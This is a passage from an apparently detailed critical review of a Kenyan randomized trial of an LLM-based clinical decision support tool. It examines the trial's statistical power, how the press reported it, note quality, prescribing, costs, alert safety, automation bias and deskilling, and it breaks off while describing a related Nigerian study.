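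The number of officers is the harder limit. Under the plan's assumptions, 103 officers can provide at most as much information as about 18,000 independent patients, however many patients each officer sees. Detecting a 23% reduction takes about 26,000 independent patients, so enrolling patients at Penda for longer would not have been enough. A trial of this kind would also need to recruit officers from other clinics.

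*Questions We Forget To Ask When Designing an RCT* (2026), a talk by the biostatistician Frank Harrell, describes this as a common failing. Harrell says many trials are futile because their fixed sample size suits an effect larger than the smallest one that would matter to patients. A drug with serious side effects might be worth using only if its benefit is large. But a check that costs four cents and interrupts the officer now and then would probably be worth having if it reduced treatment failures by 10% or 20%, and this trial had little chance of detecting a reduction of that size.

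### The larger trial that did not happen

Two much larger estimates have circulated since the trial ended. Agweyu and colleagues say in their article that more than 100,000 patients would be needed. Bilal Mateen of PATH puts the figure at about 139,000 in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR story on Michigan Public.

The first number refers to hospitalizations and deaths, not treatment failure. After the first meeting of the trial's safety board, PATH hired two independent academics, Jishnu Das and Sam Watson, to work out how many more patients the trial would need to add a reduction in serious adverse events as another primary outcome. Their simulations showed that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Only 31 of the 9,347 analyzed patients (0.3%) died or went to the hospital.

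It is less clear which outcome the second number, 139,000, refers to. NPR's reporter introduces it with a remark by Mateen that treatment failures are "just too rare in primary care", so a reader would take it to be the number of patients needed for that outcome. But the calculations for both outcomes give similar numbers. Detecting a 23% reduction in hospitalizations and deaths would take about 143,000 patients, before any allowance for clustering or losses, and the table shows that detecting a 13% reduction in treatment failures would take about 142,000. The figure most likely comes from the work on serious events, the only calculation of this kind that the researchers describe. If so, the story makes the trial's main question look about three times as hard to answer as it is.

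The researchers decided against extending the trial after discussions with stakeholders, citing logistics and resources. They had enrolled about 113 patients a day. At that pace, reaching 100,000 patients would have taken over two more years, by which time newer models would have replaced GPT-4o.

The researchers ran the simulations on July 25, 2025, nine days after enrollment ended and five days before the last patients were due for their final call. They say the simulations used initial results, but don't say whether those results were split by group. If they had then enrolled more patients because the early figures looked promising, the usual P value would no longer have been valid, because a team that can stop or continue depending on what it sees has more than one chance of a lucky result. Stopping at the planned size avoided this problem, but it also meant giving up the chance to find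 out whether a reduction of about a quarter was real.

### Two versions of the result in the press

The University of Birmingham's announcement, published with the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, gives the raw failure rates, 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without, and reports that the difference was not significant, but omits the adjusted odds ratio. A reader would conclude that the tool made no difference or, if anything, that slightly more patients fared badly with it. The announcement correctly links the figure of 100,000 patients to hospitalization and death.

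The NPR story published by Michigan Public reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that did not reach significance, but gives no counts for either group. More patients actually had treatment failures with the tool than without it, and the 23% decrease is an estimate of what would have happened if the groups had been comparable. The story also attributes the lack of significance to the small number of failures, without mentioning that the trial was designed to detect an effect more than twice as large.

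Each statement in the two accounts is defensible, but reading only one account would leave a misleading impression. A fair summary would be that slightly more patients had treatment failures with the tool than without it, but the estimate favored the tool after the researchers allowed for differences between clinics and officers, and chance could explain either result.

Shorter notices of the trial left out more. The clinicians' reference service epocrates also gave only the raw percentages. Pkhakadze (2026), a *Takeaway* brief for the news site of the Georgian Medical Journal, had a headline saying that the tool "Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care". The trial did not detect a benefit, but that does not show that there is none.

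## Did notes, treatment and prescribing improve?

The two groups differed most clearly in their records. The six Kenyan family physicians who decided which patients' treatment had failed also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. For each visit, they rated three statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Agweyu and colleagues report that ratings were better with AI Consult on all three statements.

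| Statement | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded diagnosis was appropriate | 1.74 | 1.28–2.36 |
| The documentation was comprehensive | 1.68 | 1.24–2.27 |
| The recorded treatment plan was appropriate | 1.71 | 1.25–2.34 |

Each P value is below 0.001, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear how large it was, and whether officers made better decisions or just wrote better notes.

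### Odds ratios on a five-point scale

Treatment failure is a yes-or-no outcome, so each group has only one set of odds. A five-point scale can be split into higher and lower ratings in four places, and each split has its own odds. The trial used a proportional-odds model, which assumes that the tool multiplies all four odds by the same number. An odds ratio of 1.71 for the treatment plan therefore means that the odds of "agree" or better were 1.71 times as high with the tool, as were the odds of "strongly agree".

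The table below applies an odds ratio of 1.7 to an invented set of ratings. Without the tool, 70% of these plans are rated "agree" or better, which is odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying by 1.7 gives odds of 3.97, or 80% of plans.

| Rating of the treatment plan | Without the tool (invented) | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| "Disagree" or better | 95% | 97% |
| "Neutral" or better | 85% | 91% |
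| "Agree" or better | 70% | 80% |
| "Strongly agree" | 25% | 36% |

The gain implied by this odds ratio depends on how many plans would have earned "agree" or better without the tool. If half would have, the share would rise by 13 percentage points, and if 90% would have, it would rise by only 4. The gain for the two groups as a whole would be slightly smaller than these figures, because the model compares officers of similar underlying quality.

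The article shows the actual ratings in a bar chart without printed percentages, so readers cannot calculate exactly how many more visits had an appropriate plan. The raw scores, due for release by late June 2027, should make that calculation possible and show where on the scale the ratings improved. A patient gains more when a poor plan becomes acceptable than when a good plan becomes excellent, but the statistical model counts both as the same kind of improvement.

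According to epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026), officers with the tool were "about 70% more likely" to record an appropriate diagnosis, a comprehensive note and a sound plan. That wording confuses odds with probability. In the invented example, the share of good plans rises from 70% to 80%, which makes a good plan 14% more likely. A 70% increase would bring the share to an impossible 119%.

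### Better decisions or better notes?

Like the raters in the quality-improvement study, the physicians judged only the notes, so they may have given higher ratings to fuller records of the same care. This is more likely because officers could copy parts of the tool's reply into the notes. An officer could add a sentence about warning signs without mentioning them to the patient. But copied text can also reflect a real change in care, as when the tool recommends a lower dose and the officer copies the recommendation and prescribes that dose. Agweyu and colleagues do not report how often officers copied text or how much of the rated notes came from GPT-4o.

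Text copied from the tool could also have revealed which officers had it. The physicians judged treatment failure from summaries that omitted the patient's group and the tool's output, but the article describes no such precaution for the ratings of notes. According to the University of Birmingham's announcement, the raters did not know whether an officer had used AI, and epocrates also calls the review blinded. The announcement may well be right, since several of the trial's authors work in Birmingham, but raters could still have recognized the model's style in an unlabeled note. The same panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts, so its members could have learned that style. A physician who recognized the wording might have rated the note more generously, or more harshly out of distrust of AI.

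The three odds ratios are also suspiciously similar. In the quality-improvement study, Korom and colleagues found error reductions equivalent to odds ratios of about 1.6 for the history but only 1.3 for diagnosis and treatment. The similarity in the trial could reflect a halo effect, in which a full, well-worded note makes a rater more generous about the diagnosis and the plan too. It could also be a coincidence, because the intervals are wide.

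In at least one reported case, the tool changed a patient's care as well as the wording of the notes. In the story on Michigan Public, Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, describes seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. Then she got a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart, and she heard a whoosh through the stethoscope. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. One case chosen for a news story can't show how often this happens, and Njeri says the advice is helpful about half the time.

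A stronger test would have a second physician examine the same patients, as Abaluck and colleagues did in Nigeria. The Kenyan trial did not do this, but it measured several specific actions, such as prescriptions and referrals, and well-worded notes are less likely to inflate these measures.

### Fever, malaria, blood pressure and malnutrition

In its March 2025 summary of the trial, PATH listed high blood pressure, diabetes, malnutrition in young children, and prescriptions of antibiotics and malaria drugs as things the tool might improve. The researchers therefore did not pick these measures after seeing the results. PATH chose the conditions because they are common and often go untreated or misdiagnosed. The table gives the counts Agweyu and colleagues report.

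| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision on antibiotics, temperature of 38 °C or more | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| Malaria drug given after a negative test or no test | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 0.76 (0.17–3.43) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |
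| Treatment started after that diagnosis | 36 of 153 (24%) | 23 of 132 (17%) | 0.68 (0.37–1.23) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed, children under five | 43 of 120 (36%) | 49 of 130 (38%) | 0.91 (0.50–1.64) |
| Child referred to a nutritionist | 35 of 120 (29%) | 44 of 130 (34%) | 1.14 (0.61–2.13) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The malaria result is almost uninformative because only 59 patients received a malaria drug and the interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm.

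The antibiotic result is more telling because AI Consult's instructions call for a red alert when a drug is unnecessary, so the tool should have improved these decisions. In both groups, fewer than half of the officers' decisions to prescribe or withhold antibiotics were correct. The panel considered antibiotics appropriate for 48 of the feverish patients in the control group, but officers prescribed them to 135. In the tool group, the numbers were 29 and 110. By these counts, at least 64% of the antibiotic prescriptions without the tool and 74% of those with it were unnecessary, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

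Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit of giving antibiotics for fever may be too ingrained for the tool to change, but they also note that the group was small. When antibiotics were appropriate, the panel found fault with the prescription in 14 of 48 cases without the tool and 5 of 29 with it. Clinicians with the tool may have chosen the drug or dose better, but there were too few cases to show this.

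If officers with the tool had improved on these actions as much as they did in the ratings of their written treatment plans, the odds ratios for correct antibiotic decisions and for starting blood pressure treatment would be about 1.7. Both intervals end below that. The treatment ratings are also compatible with an odds ratio of 1.3, which is within the antibiotic interval but above the upper end of the blood pressure interval, 1.23. The comparison is rough because a rating scale differs from a yes-or-no outcome. Starting fewer patients on blood pressure drugs at a first visit is not necessarily worse care, since one high reading may need repeating.

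Both sets of results could be right. The ratings covered every kind of complaint, while the antibiotic analysis covered 315 patients and the malnutrition analysis 250. The tool might have helped more with problems that the trial did not count separately, such as overlooked anemia. In the quality-improvement study, physicians found fewer wrong medicines and fewer missing patient instructions in the notes of officers who had the tool.

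The trial provides strong evidence that the tool improved documentation, but weaker evidence that it improved care. The evidence on care comes mostly from the same written records, and the specific actions that the trial counted did not clearly improve. Agweyu and colleagues describe the evidence as strong for both.

### Fewer patients at risk of diabetes

Only one of the prespecified measures of specific conditions differed significantly, and at first sight it favors the control group. Without the tool, 1,578 of 2,896 patients (54%) were classed in officers' records as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 1,447 of 2,904 (50%) with it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.88 (interval 0.78 to 0.98, P = 0.023).

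Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool helped officers recognize patients who already had diabetes. If so, those patients would have moved from the "at risk" category to "known diabetes", and the lower figure would be a sign of better care.

This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. At the control group's rate, about 1,582 patients in the tool group would have been at risk, 135 more than the trial recorded. To close that gap, the tool would have had to reveal established diabetes in about 135 additional patients, nearly 5% of the adults in its group. The article reports 33 patients diagnosed with diabetes in the control group and 32 in the tool group. If those counts include people with established diabetes, the suggested shift did not happen; otherwise, the article lacks the figure needed to check. GPT-4o receives only what the officer types during the current visit, so it could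 point to established diabetes only if the officer had already entered a clue, such as a diabetes drug.

There are simpler explanations. The article does not define "at risk", but the definition must be broad if it covers half of a young group of patients. If it depends on weight or family history, the tool could have changed only whether officers recorded those facts, and one group may simply have had more patients at risk.

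The difference may also be due to chance. The researchers calculated nine odds ratios for prescribing and the sentinel conditions without adjusting for the number of tests. If the tool had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one P value below 0.05. A simple correction for nine tests would lower the threshold to about 0.006, and the diabetes result does not meet it. The ratings of notes would meet an even stricter threshold.

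Officers tested only 92 of the patients classified as at risk in the control group (5.8%) and 74 in the AI Consult group (5.1%). In each group, about three-quarters of those diagnosed with diabetes started treatment.

### What patients noticed

Research assistants interviewed some of the patients on the day of their visit, and the results cover 411 patients from the control group and 415 from the tool group. The patients rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend the clinic, whether the officer had addressed their concerns, how thorough the visit was, and how clearly the officer had explained the next steps.

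The median satisfaction score was 4 in both groups, and the middle half of the scores ran from 4 to 5. The adjusted odds ratio for high satisfaction was 1.02, with an interval from 0.70 to 1.49. Most patients gave high scores, so the survey had little room to show an improvement. It could more easily have shown a serious drop in satisfaction, but it did not.

Patients did not know whether their officer had AI Consult, so their survey answers show only that the tool did not make visits noticeably worse. They don't show how patients would feel if an officer read the advice aloud or told them that the tool had flagged the diagnosis. This finding is narrower than the claim by Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, who presents the trial in the Birmingham announcement as evidence that AI can fit into clinical work without undermining patients' trust.

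Visits were also about the same length, with a median of 11 minutes in both groups. The middle half lasted 7 to 17 minutes without the tool and 8 to 17 with it. Of the patients interviewed, 95% thought the length was just right.

A statistical test still found that visits were slightly longer with the tool (P = 0.031), by an estimated zero to one minute. Two groups can have the same median but differ in this test because it compares the full range of visit lengths. The test treated every visit as independent, though some officers and clinics are faster than others, so the P value is probably too low. The researchers also added this analysis after the trial was under way.

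Even one minute per patient would matter in a busy clinic. Njeri says that her team may see five or six patients an hour, which matches the trial's median. An officer can see about 5.5 patients an hour at 11 minutes each, and 5 at 12 minutes. The gap in the quality-improvement study was much larger, at more than three minutes. Penda had made the tool faster during that study, and officers in the trial were under less pressure to clear every alert. Either might explain the smaller gap in the trial, but the trial was not designed to test these explanations.

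### Four cents for the model, fifteen cents less for antibiotics

Running GPT-4o cost an average of $0.04 per patient, based on the tokens used in each visit and OpenAI's price per token. The researchers also compared spending on medicines. Antibiotics were the largest category, averaging $3.85 per patient without the tool and $3.71 with it. After adjustment for officers and clinics, the difference was $0.15 (95% confidence interval $0.04 to $0.25).

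Subtracting the cost of the model leaves a net saving of $0.11 per patient. If the true saving on antibiotics is at the low end of the interval, it only equals the cost of the model. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that such tools can produce net savings in day-to-day operation, though they acknowledge that a full accounting would be more complicated.

The antibiotic saving is uncertain. The researchers compared spending on several categories of medicine post hoc, and it was similar in almost all categories other than antibiotics. The confidence interval for the antibiotic saving implies a P value of about 0.005, which is stronger evidence than for the diabetes result, but the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons.

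The mix of illnesses might also explain part of the difference. Officers recorded a respiratory diagnosis for 36.7% of patients in the control group and 33.9% in the tool group, and the cost model did not adjust for diagnosis. If patients with respiratory illness received $2 more in antibiotics than other patients, this imbalance would account for about 6 of the 15 cents. But the tool may have influenced some of those diagnoses, so adjusting for them could remove part of a real effect.

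It is also unclear what officers did differently. The Birmingham announcement attributes the saving to "more cost-conscious prescribing choices" and describes overall antibiotic prescribing as similar in the two groups. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics, or that an analysis of all patients could detect a change in prescribing too small to see among those with a fever. Elsewhere they attribute the saving to reduced prescribing. The article gives prescribing rates only for patients with a fever, so readers can't tell whether officers prescribed fewer antibiotics, cheaper ones or shorter courses. A switch to cheaper drugs would save money but do little to slow antibiotic resistance.

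Penda pays OpenAI for the model, but patients and insurers pay for the medicines, so Penda may not receive the saving. Insurance covered about 56% of visits in the quality-improvement study, and patients paid cash for the rest. If the trial's figures are the prices Penda charged, cheaper prescriptions mean less revenue for its clinics.

A full comparison would include total spending on each patient, including the extra tests and referrals that alerts may prompt, and any extra time officers spend. It would also include the work of building and maintaining the software, updating the prompt, training officers and checking the advice for safety. Korom and colleagues describe peer champions, weekly coaching and a data system that let managers follow more than 8,000 of the model's replies a day. The trial did not repeat that campaign, but it used software that Penda had spent more than a year improving.

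If the trial's patients were typical, a net $0.11 per visit across Penda's 400,000 visits a year would leave $44,000 to cover all of this. A smaller provider would spread its fixed costs over fewer visits. Penda and its software vendor offer outsiders a demonstration copy of the system for a $700 setup fee and up to $500 a month in hosting. A working installation might cost more or less. At $500 a month, hosting would cost 1.5 cents per visit across all of Penda's clinics, but about 24 cents per visit at a single clinic of average size, more than the entire saving on antibiotics.

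## Were the alerts safe, and did clinicians follow them?

AI Consult requires officers to acknowledge a red alert but not to act on it, so the alert's effect on a patient depends on both the advice and the officer's response. The trial's panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed both for 1,000 red alerts.

Agweyu and colleagues report that the panel rated 494 of these alerts as definitely safe and appropriate and 424 as mostly so, or 91.8% in total. The panel was neutral about 40 (4.0%), and rated 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 as unsafe and inappropriate. The last two groups make up 4.2% of the alerts, though the true share could be from about 3.1% to 5.6% because of chance. This is lower than the 7.8% of replies that contained harmful advice in the 2024 records, but those replies were much longer, so the difference doesn't show that the advice became safer.

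The rating scale combines safety with appropriateness but does not measure whether an alert was worth the interruption, so a reminder to record something trivial could score well. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer in the Michigan Public story, says that even the recommendations she doesn't find helpful are rarely wrong. The trial's article does not report how the researchers chose the 1,000 alerts or how often the panel's members agreed with one another.

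### Good advice ignored, bad advice followed

Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 (57.3%) and not at all in 232 (23.2%). The table combines these responses with the panel's ratings, using the counts in the trial's flow diagram.

| Panel's rating of the alert | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Followed at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
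| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | 130 | 234 | 130 | 74% |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | 50 | 298 | 76 | 82% |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 | 78% |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 | 6 | 14 | 11 | 65% |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 45% |

Officers at least partly followed 712 of the 918 safe alerts (78%) and 25 of the 42 unsafe or inappropriate ones (60%). With so few unsafe or inappropriate alerts, the true share for that group could be from about 45% to 73%. Still, officers seem to have had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

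This differs from the 2024 records, in which officers adopted harmful advice more often than helpful advice. Part of the difference may come from how the two studies measured whether officers followed advice. An officer who left a note unchanged would not count as having followed a red alert in the trial, but could have counted as having adopted bad advice in 2024.

The article does not report how many visits produced a red alert. By the end of the quality-improvement study, 35% of visits with officers who had the tool produced one. If the share was the same in the trial and each of those visits had one red alert, officers followed safe advice at least partly in about one visit in four, and unsafe or inappropriate advice in about one in 115.

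Officers ignored good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice (206 cases to 25). Pressing them to act on every red alert would have put 206 more safe recommendations into effect among these 1,000 alerts, but also 17 unsafe or inappropriate ones that they had rejected.

### Were officers wrong to disregard alerts?

The panel considered the officer's response to the alert justified in 284 of the 1,000 cases (28.4%). It approved of 180 of the 195 decisions to follow an alert fully, 86 of the 573 decisions to follow one partly, and 18 of the 232 decisions not to follow one. Most of the responses it considered unjustified (487 of 716) were partial ones.

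A partial response can be nearly complete. Suppose an officer gets an alert to count a child's breaths and look for skin drawing in between the ribs, and records only the breathing rate. The officer has dealt with the more important gap but followed only part of the advice.

The panel's judgments of officers' decisions may also largely repeat its ratings of the alerts. Officers fully followed 180 alerts that the panel rated safe and 15 that it rated neutral or worse. The panel also judged 180 of these decisions justified and 15 unjustified. The flow diagram doesn't trace individual alerts through all three steps, so the match could be a coincidence. But the counts would also match if the panel judged fully following an alert justified whenever it had rated the alert safe, and unjustified otherwise.

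Officers sometimes have good reasons not to follow sound advice. For example, the patient may be unable to pay for a test or may already have left. The article does not say whether the panel knew the officers' reasons. The 206 safe alerts that officers did not follow at all are better evidence of wasted advice than the 716 unjustified decisions. The panel accepted only 18 refusals in total, so it considered at least 188 of the 206 unjustified, which is nearly one in five of the red alerts it reviewed.

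A lot of advice was wasted, but officers did not disregard the tool as they had when Penda first introduced automatic checks. The trial had no campaign to encourage responses, yet officers left only 23% of the reviewed alerts without any response, close to the 20% left-in-red rate that the campaign in the quality-improvement study had achieved. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that officers kept the habit of responding after that campaign ended.

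### Mistakes that produced no red alert

A review of red alerts can show how often the tool raises a false or dangerous alarm, but not how often it misses a mistake, because a missed mistake gets a green tick or a yellow bell instead. A tool that gave a red alert for one obvious error a week would do very well in such a review, even if it missed every other error.

Missed errors may well be more common than bad alerts. In the quality-improvement study, physicians found errors in about a fifth of the diagnoses and a third of the treatments that were left green. Many of these errors were probably minor, but a green rating is weak evidence that a visit went well.

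A miss harms the patient if the green tick makes the officer less careful, but not if the officer would have made the same mistake without the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the readers typically found 71% on their own but only 39% with the AI. The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, and reading an X-ray is a different task from treating a patient with a cough. But an officer who sees a green tick could similarly miss mistakes they would otherwise have caught.

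The trial did not measure this effect, but others may be able to look for it in the data. The researchers plan to release the officers' de-identified notes with the tool's replies and colors. Physicians could then review a sample of visits that received only green ticks and count the errors in them.

### Hospitalizations and deaths

The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events: 27 hospitalizations and 6 deaths. Of the analyzed patients, 17 of 4,654 in the control group (0.4%) and 14 of 4,693 in the AI Consult group (0.3%) had at least one such event. The article doesn't explain why there are 33 events but 31 patients. Some patients may have been hospitalized and then died, or some events may have happened to patients the researchers removed before the analysis. The article also doesn't report deaths by group.

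Research assistants from outside Penda asked about these events in their follow-up calls, and the trial team checked clinical records where necessary. A study physician reviewed each case with the principal investigator. The panel of family physicians then made the final decision about its cause. They found that the patients had received appropriate care and that the tool had not caused any of the events.

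Case reviews of this kind work best for detecting obvious harm, such as a bad reaction to a drug the tool recommended, and less well for detecting harm from false reassurance. If an officer sees a green tick and sends home a patient with early sepsis, a reviewer will find no dangerous advice in the record and cannot know whether the officer would have examined the patient more carefully without the tick.

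Comparing the groups can detect both kinds of harm because it doesn't depend on explaining individual cases, but it needs many more events than this trial had. After adjusting for officers and clinics, the odds ratio for hospitalization or death was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.94). At the control group's rate of 3.7 per 1,000 patients, the tool might therefore prevent nearly 3 serious events per 1,000 patients or cause more than 3. The uncertainty is even greater for deaths alone. If the six deaths had split evenly between the groups, the result would still be compatible with a sevenfold difference in either direction.

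The researchers also planned this comparison only after the trial was under way. To show that the tool was no more dangerous than ordinary care, they would have had to set a noninferiority margin (the largest increase in risk they would accept) in advance, then show that the whole confidence interval lay below it. With a margin of a 25% increase in the odds, the trial would have failed, since its interval extends to an increase of 94%. Even if the tool has no effect on serious events, a trial would need about 630 of them to have an 80% chance of meeting that margin, by a standard calculation. At this trial's event rate, that means about 190,000 patients, before allowing for clustering.

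### What "safe" means here

The abstract states that the tool "was safe". Here, "safe" means that the panel rated most red alerts as safe, that reviewers did not attribute any hospitalization or death within 14 days to the tool, and that these events were not clearly more common in the group that had it. It does not mean that the tool is as safe as ordinary care, and Agweyu and colleagues warn in their discussion against reading the lack of a difference as "evidence of safety equivalence".

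Even if the reviewers were right in every case, the trial could have missed a rare harm. An event that occurs in none of 4,693 patients could still have a true rate as high as about 1 in 1,600. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be about 250 serious events. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency care on arrival, for whom wrong advice could be most dangerous.

The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre announcement uses the more careful phrase "no evidence of harm", but then states that hospitalizations and deaths were similar in the two groups. The observed rates were similar, but with 31 patients affected, they could easily have been similar even if the tool had raised the risk by half.

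### Who oversaw the trial

An independent five-member safety board could recommend that the researchers change, suspend or stop the trial. The researchers had to report every serious event to the board, the sponsor and the ethics committees within 48 hours of learning of it, and send a detailed report within days.

The board held its first review after 1,000 patients had enrolled. At the trial's average pace, this took about nine days, and only about three of those patients would have had a serious event. The board could therefore have noticed an obvious fault, such as a run of dangerous prescriptions, but not a modest increase in risk. The researchers set no formal rule for stopping early if the tool proved effective, reasoning that it only advised clinicians. The article gives no numerical threshold for harm either, so a decision to stop would have rested on the board's judgment.

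Patients had given written consent, and Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 governed how their records were handled. If the software missed identifying details as often as it did in the quality-improvement study, notes that still contained such details would have reached OpenAI's service for two or three of the trial's patients.

The ethics committee, the counties and the safety board had authority over the trial, but their role was to protect its participants, not to check AI Consult in routine use. Kenya's device regulator will not check routine use either if it keeps to its decision that the tool is outside its scope.

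The tool can change after a trial, because OpenAI updates its models and Penda can rewrite the prompt. Either change could make the advice better or worse. In their review of the 2024 records, Agweyu and colleagues call for continuous monitoring, similar to the surveillance of new drugs after approval. They doubt that companies will do this unless a regulator requires it. They also argue that unclear rules slow useful products, because a developer can't be sure whether a tool will later count as a medical device. Nicholas Okumu, the Nairobi surgeon who had urged caution about the earlier results, makes a similar point about monitoring in the Michigan Public story, warning that even an approved AI system can cause harm.

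### What clinicians said about the tool

The trial's article does not report a survey of the officers. To explain why patients noticed no difference, it cites interviews by Obong'o and colleagues, in which officers described the tool as an aid that left them in control. But those interviews were about the first version, which officers could choose not to use if they disliked it.

Researchers from PATH chose the 42 staff members at random within eight of Penda's clinics instead of relying on volunteers, who might already have liked the tool. Twenty said it complemented their own judgment, and 13 said it prompted them to take steps they had overlooked or to consider other treatments. Eight valued it as a way to learn. Seven recalled being skeptical at first or afraid that it would replace them, but training and support from colleagues eased these fears. One clinician said the tool "only enhances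 your work if you already have the right foundation".

Nine clinicians thought the tool could lengthen a visit, while 13 said it saved them from going to another room to ask a colleague. Skipping that conversation can have a drawback, because a colleague can examine the patient and GPT-4o can only respond to the notes.

Four interviewees complained that the tool misidentified medicines, and one gave the cough syrup Zefcolin as an example. Penda's instructions for the automatic version correct that error, so at least some complaints led to changes.

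Njeri used the automatic version. She compares it to a superior who tells her that she is doing all right or could do better, and says it helps her remember protocols and new guidelines. Clinical officers often work without a superior nearby, which may be part of the tool's appeal. Her account is consistent with the favorable survey results in the quality-improvement study, but neither shows that officers use the tool well.

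### Over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Sánchez's review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

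If the same pattern holds in primary care, clinical officers may be more vulnerable than doctors with longer training. But the experiment gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 test cases, a far higher error rate than there would be in practice, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

Teaching physicians about the limits of AI may not be enough to prevent the problem. In a trial that Sánchez also reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI worked through six written cases. Those who received deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial did not include untrained physicians, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the effect.

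*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a test closer to Penda's setting. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with suggestions from a tool built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In the other consultations, the tool ran unseen so the researchers could check how often physicians made the same mistakes on their own. When the tool's top suggestion was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% if they could not.

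The difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 2.08, interval 0.89 to 5.19), and the physicians' overall accuracy improved with the tool. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes it. The hidden comparison is still useful because it shows that much of what looks like physicians obeying a machine is the two making the same mistakes. Without that comparison, a reader might have blamed the tool for all of the 56%.

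AI Consult comments on an entry only after the officer has made it, which should limit over-reliance because the officer has to form an opinion first. Sánchez considers this the healthier way to use AI, though he presents the idea as a framework rather than a tested finding. Officers in the trial fully followed fewer than one in five red alerts, which doesn't suggest blind obedience. But they at least partly accepted more than half of the bad ones, and an officer in a hurry could start entering a rough first guess and letting the tool correct it.

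### Loss of skill

Officers could lose skills if they stopped practicing something that the tool did for them. Unlike over-reliance, which is a problem while the tool is running, this deskilling would appear when it is switched off. Agweyu and colleagues raise this risk, but their trial lasted only 12 weeks and did not test officers without the tool after they had used it.

Sánchez's search, which he updated in August 2026, found only one study that measured the effect directly. Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers, before and after the centers began using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

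The drop is large enough to be worrying, but the study had no control group. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have changed how they chose which patients to examine without AI. The study doesn't show whether any loss of skill would last. Colonoscopy AI also marks the screen while the doctor is looking for adenomas, so it can take over part of the search. AI Consult checks work the officer has already done, which leaves more of the practice to the officer.

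The best evidence from Penda, the quality-improvement study, suggests the opposite, since officers seemed to learn from the alerts. But the tool was still on, and they expected it to check their work. An officer may count breaths to avoid an alert, then stop counting once the alerts are turned off.

Testing whether clinicians come to depend on the tool would require taking it away. Obong’o and colleagues did not study dependence and say that little research exists on what happens when clinicians lose such a tool. The trial may offer a partial answer if Penda randomized its officers again when it began, because about half of the control group would then have just lost the tool after up to 11 weeks of use. The researchers could compare these officers' notes with those of control officers who had never had the automatic version. Worse notes from the officers who lost the tool would suggest dependence,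 while better notes would suggest that they had retained what they learned from it.

A longer test at Penda may be hard to arrange. Robert Korom told Time after the quality-improvement study that the company "probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this". Officers will still sometimes have to manage without the tool when the internet fails.

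## What trials of similar tools found elsewhere

In Kenya, physicians who read the notes rated care with AI Consult as better, but the trial detected no clear change in patient outcomes. In Kano, in northern Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues also had academic physicians judge LLM-assisted care from the records alone, but they added laboratory tests and the judgments of physicians who had examined the same patients.

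### Two plans for every patient

The study ran at two private clinics from January 30 to May 26, 2025. It involved 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma, like Kenya's clinical officers, but train mainly for outreach, prevention and basic care. They would normally have referred 77% of the study's patients to a physician, so many cases were beyond their usual work. According to the AEA RCT Registry (2025) entry, the model was the September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model.

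A health worker first saw the patient and wrote a plan, with a provisional diagnosis, the tests to order, and the medicines to give depending on the results. The LLM commented on the plan, and the worker, who was free to ignore the comments, wrote a second version. A physician then did a new assessment of the patient and provided the actual treatment. Research staff offered extra tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with matching symptoms. That evening or the next day, the physician looked at all the results and rated the worker's two plans, which were labeled only A and B.

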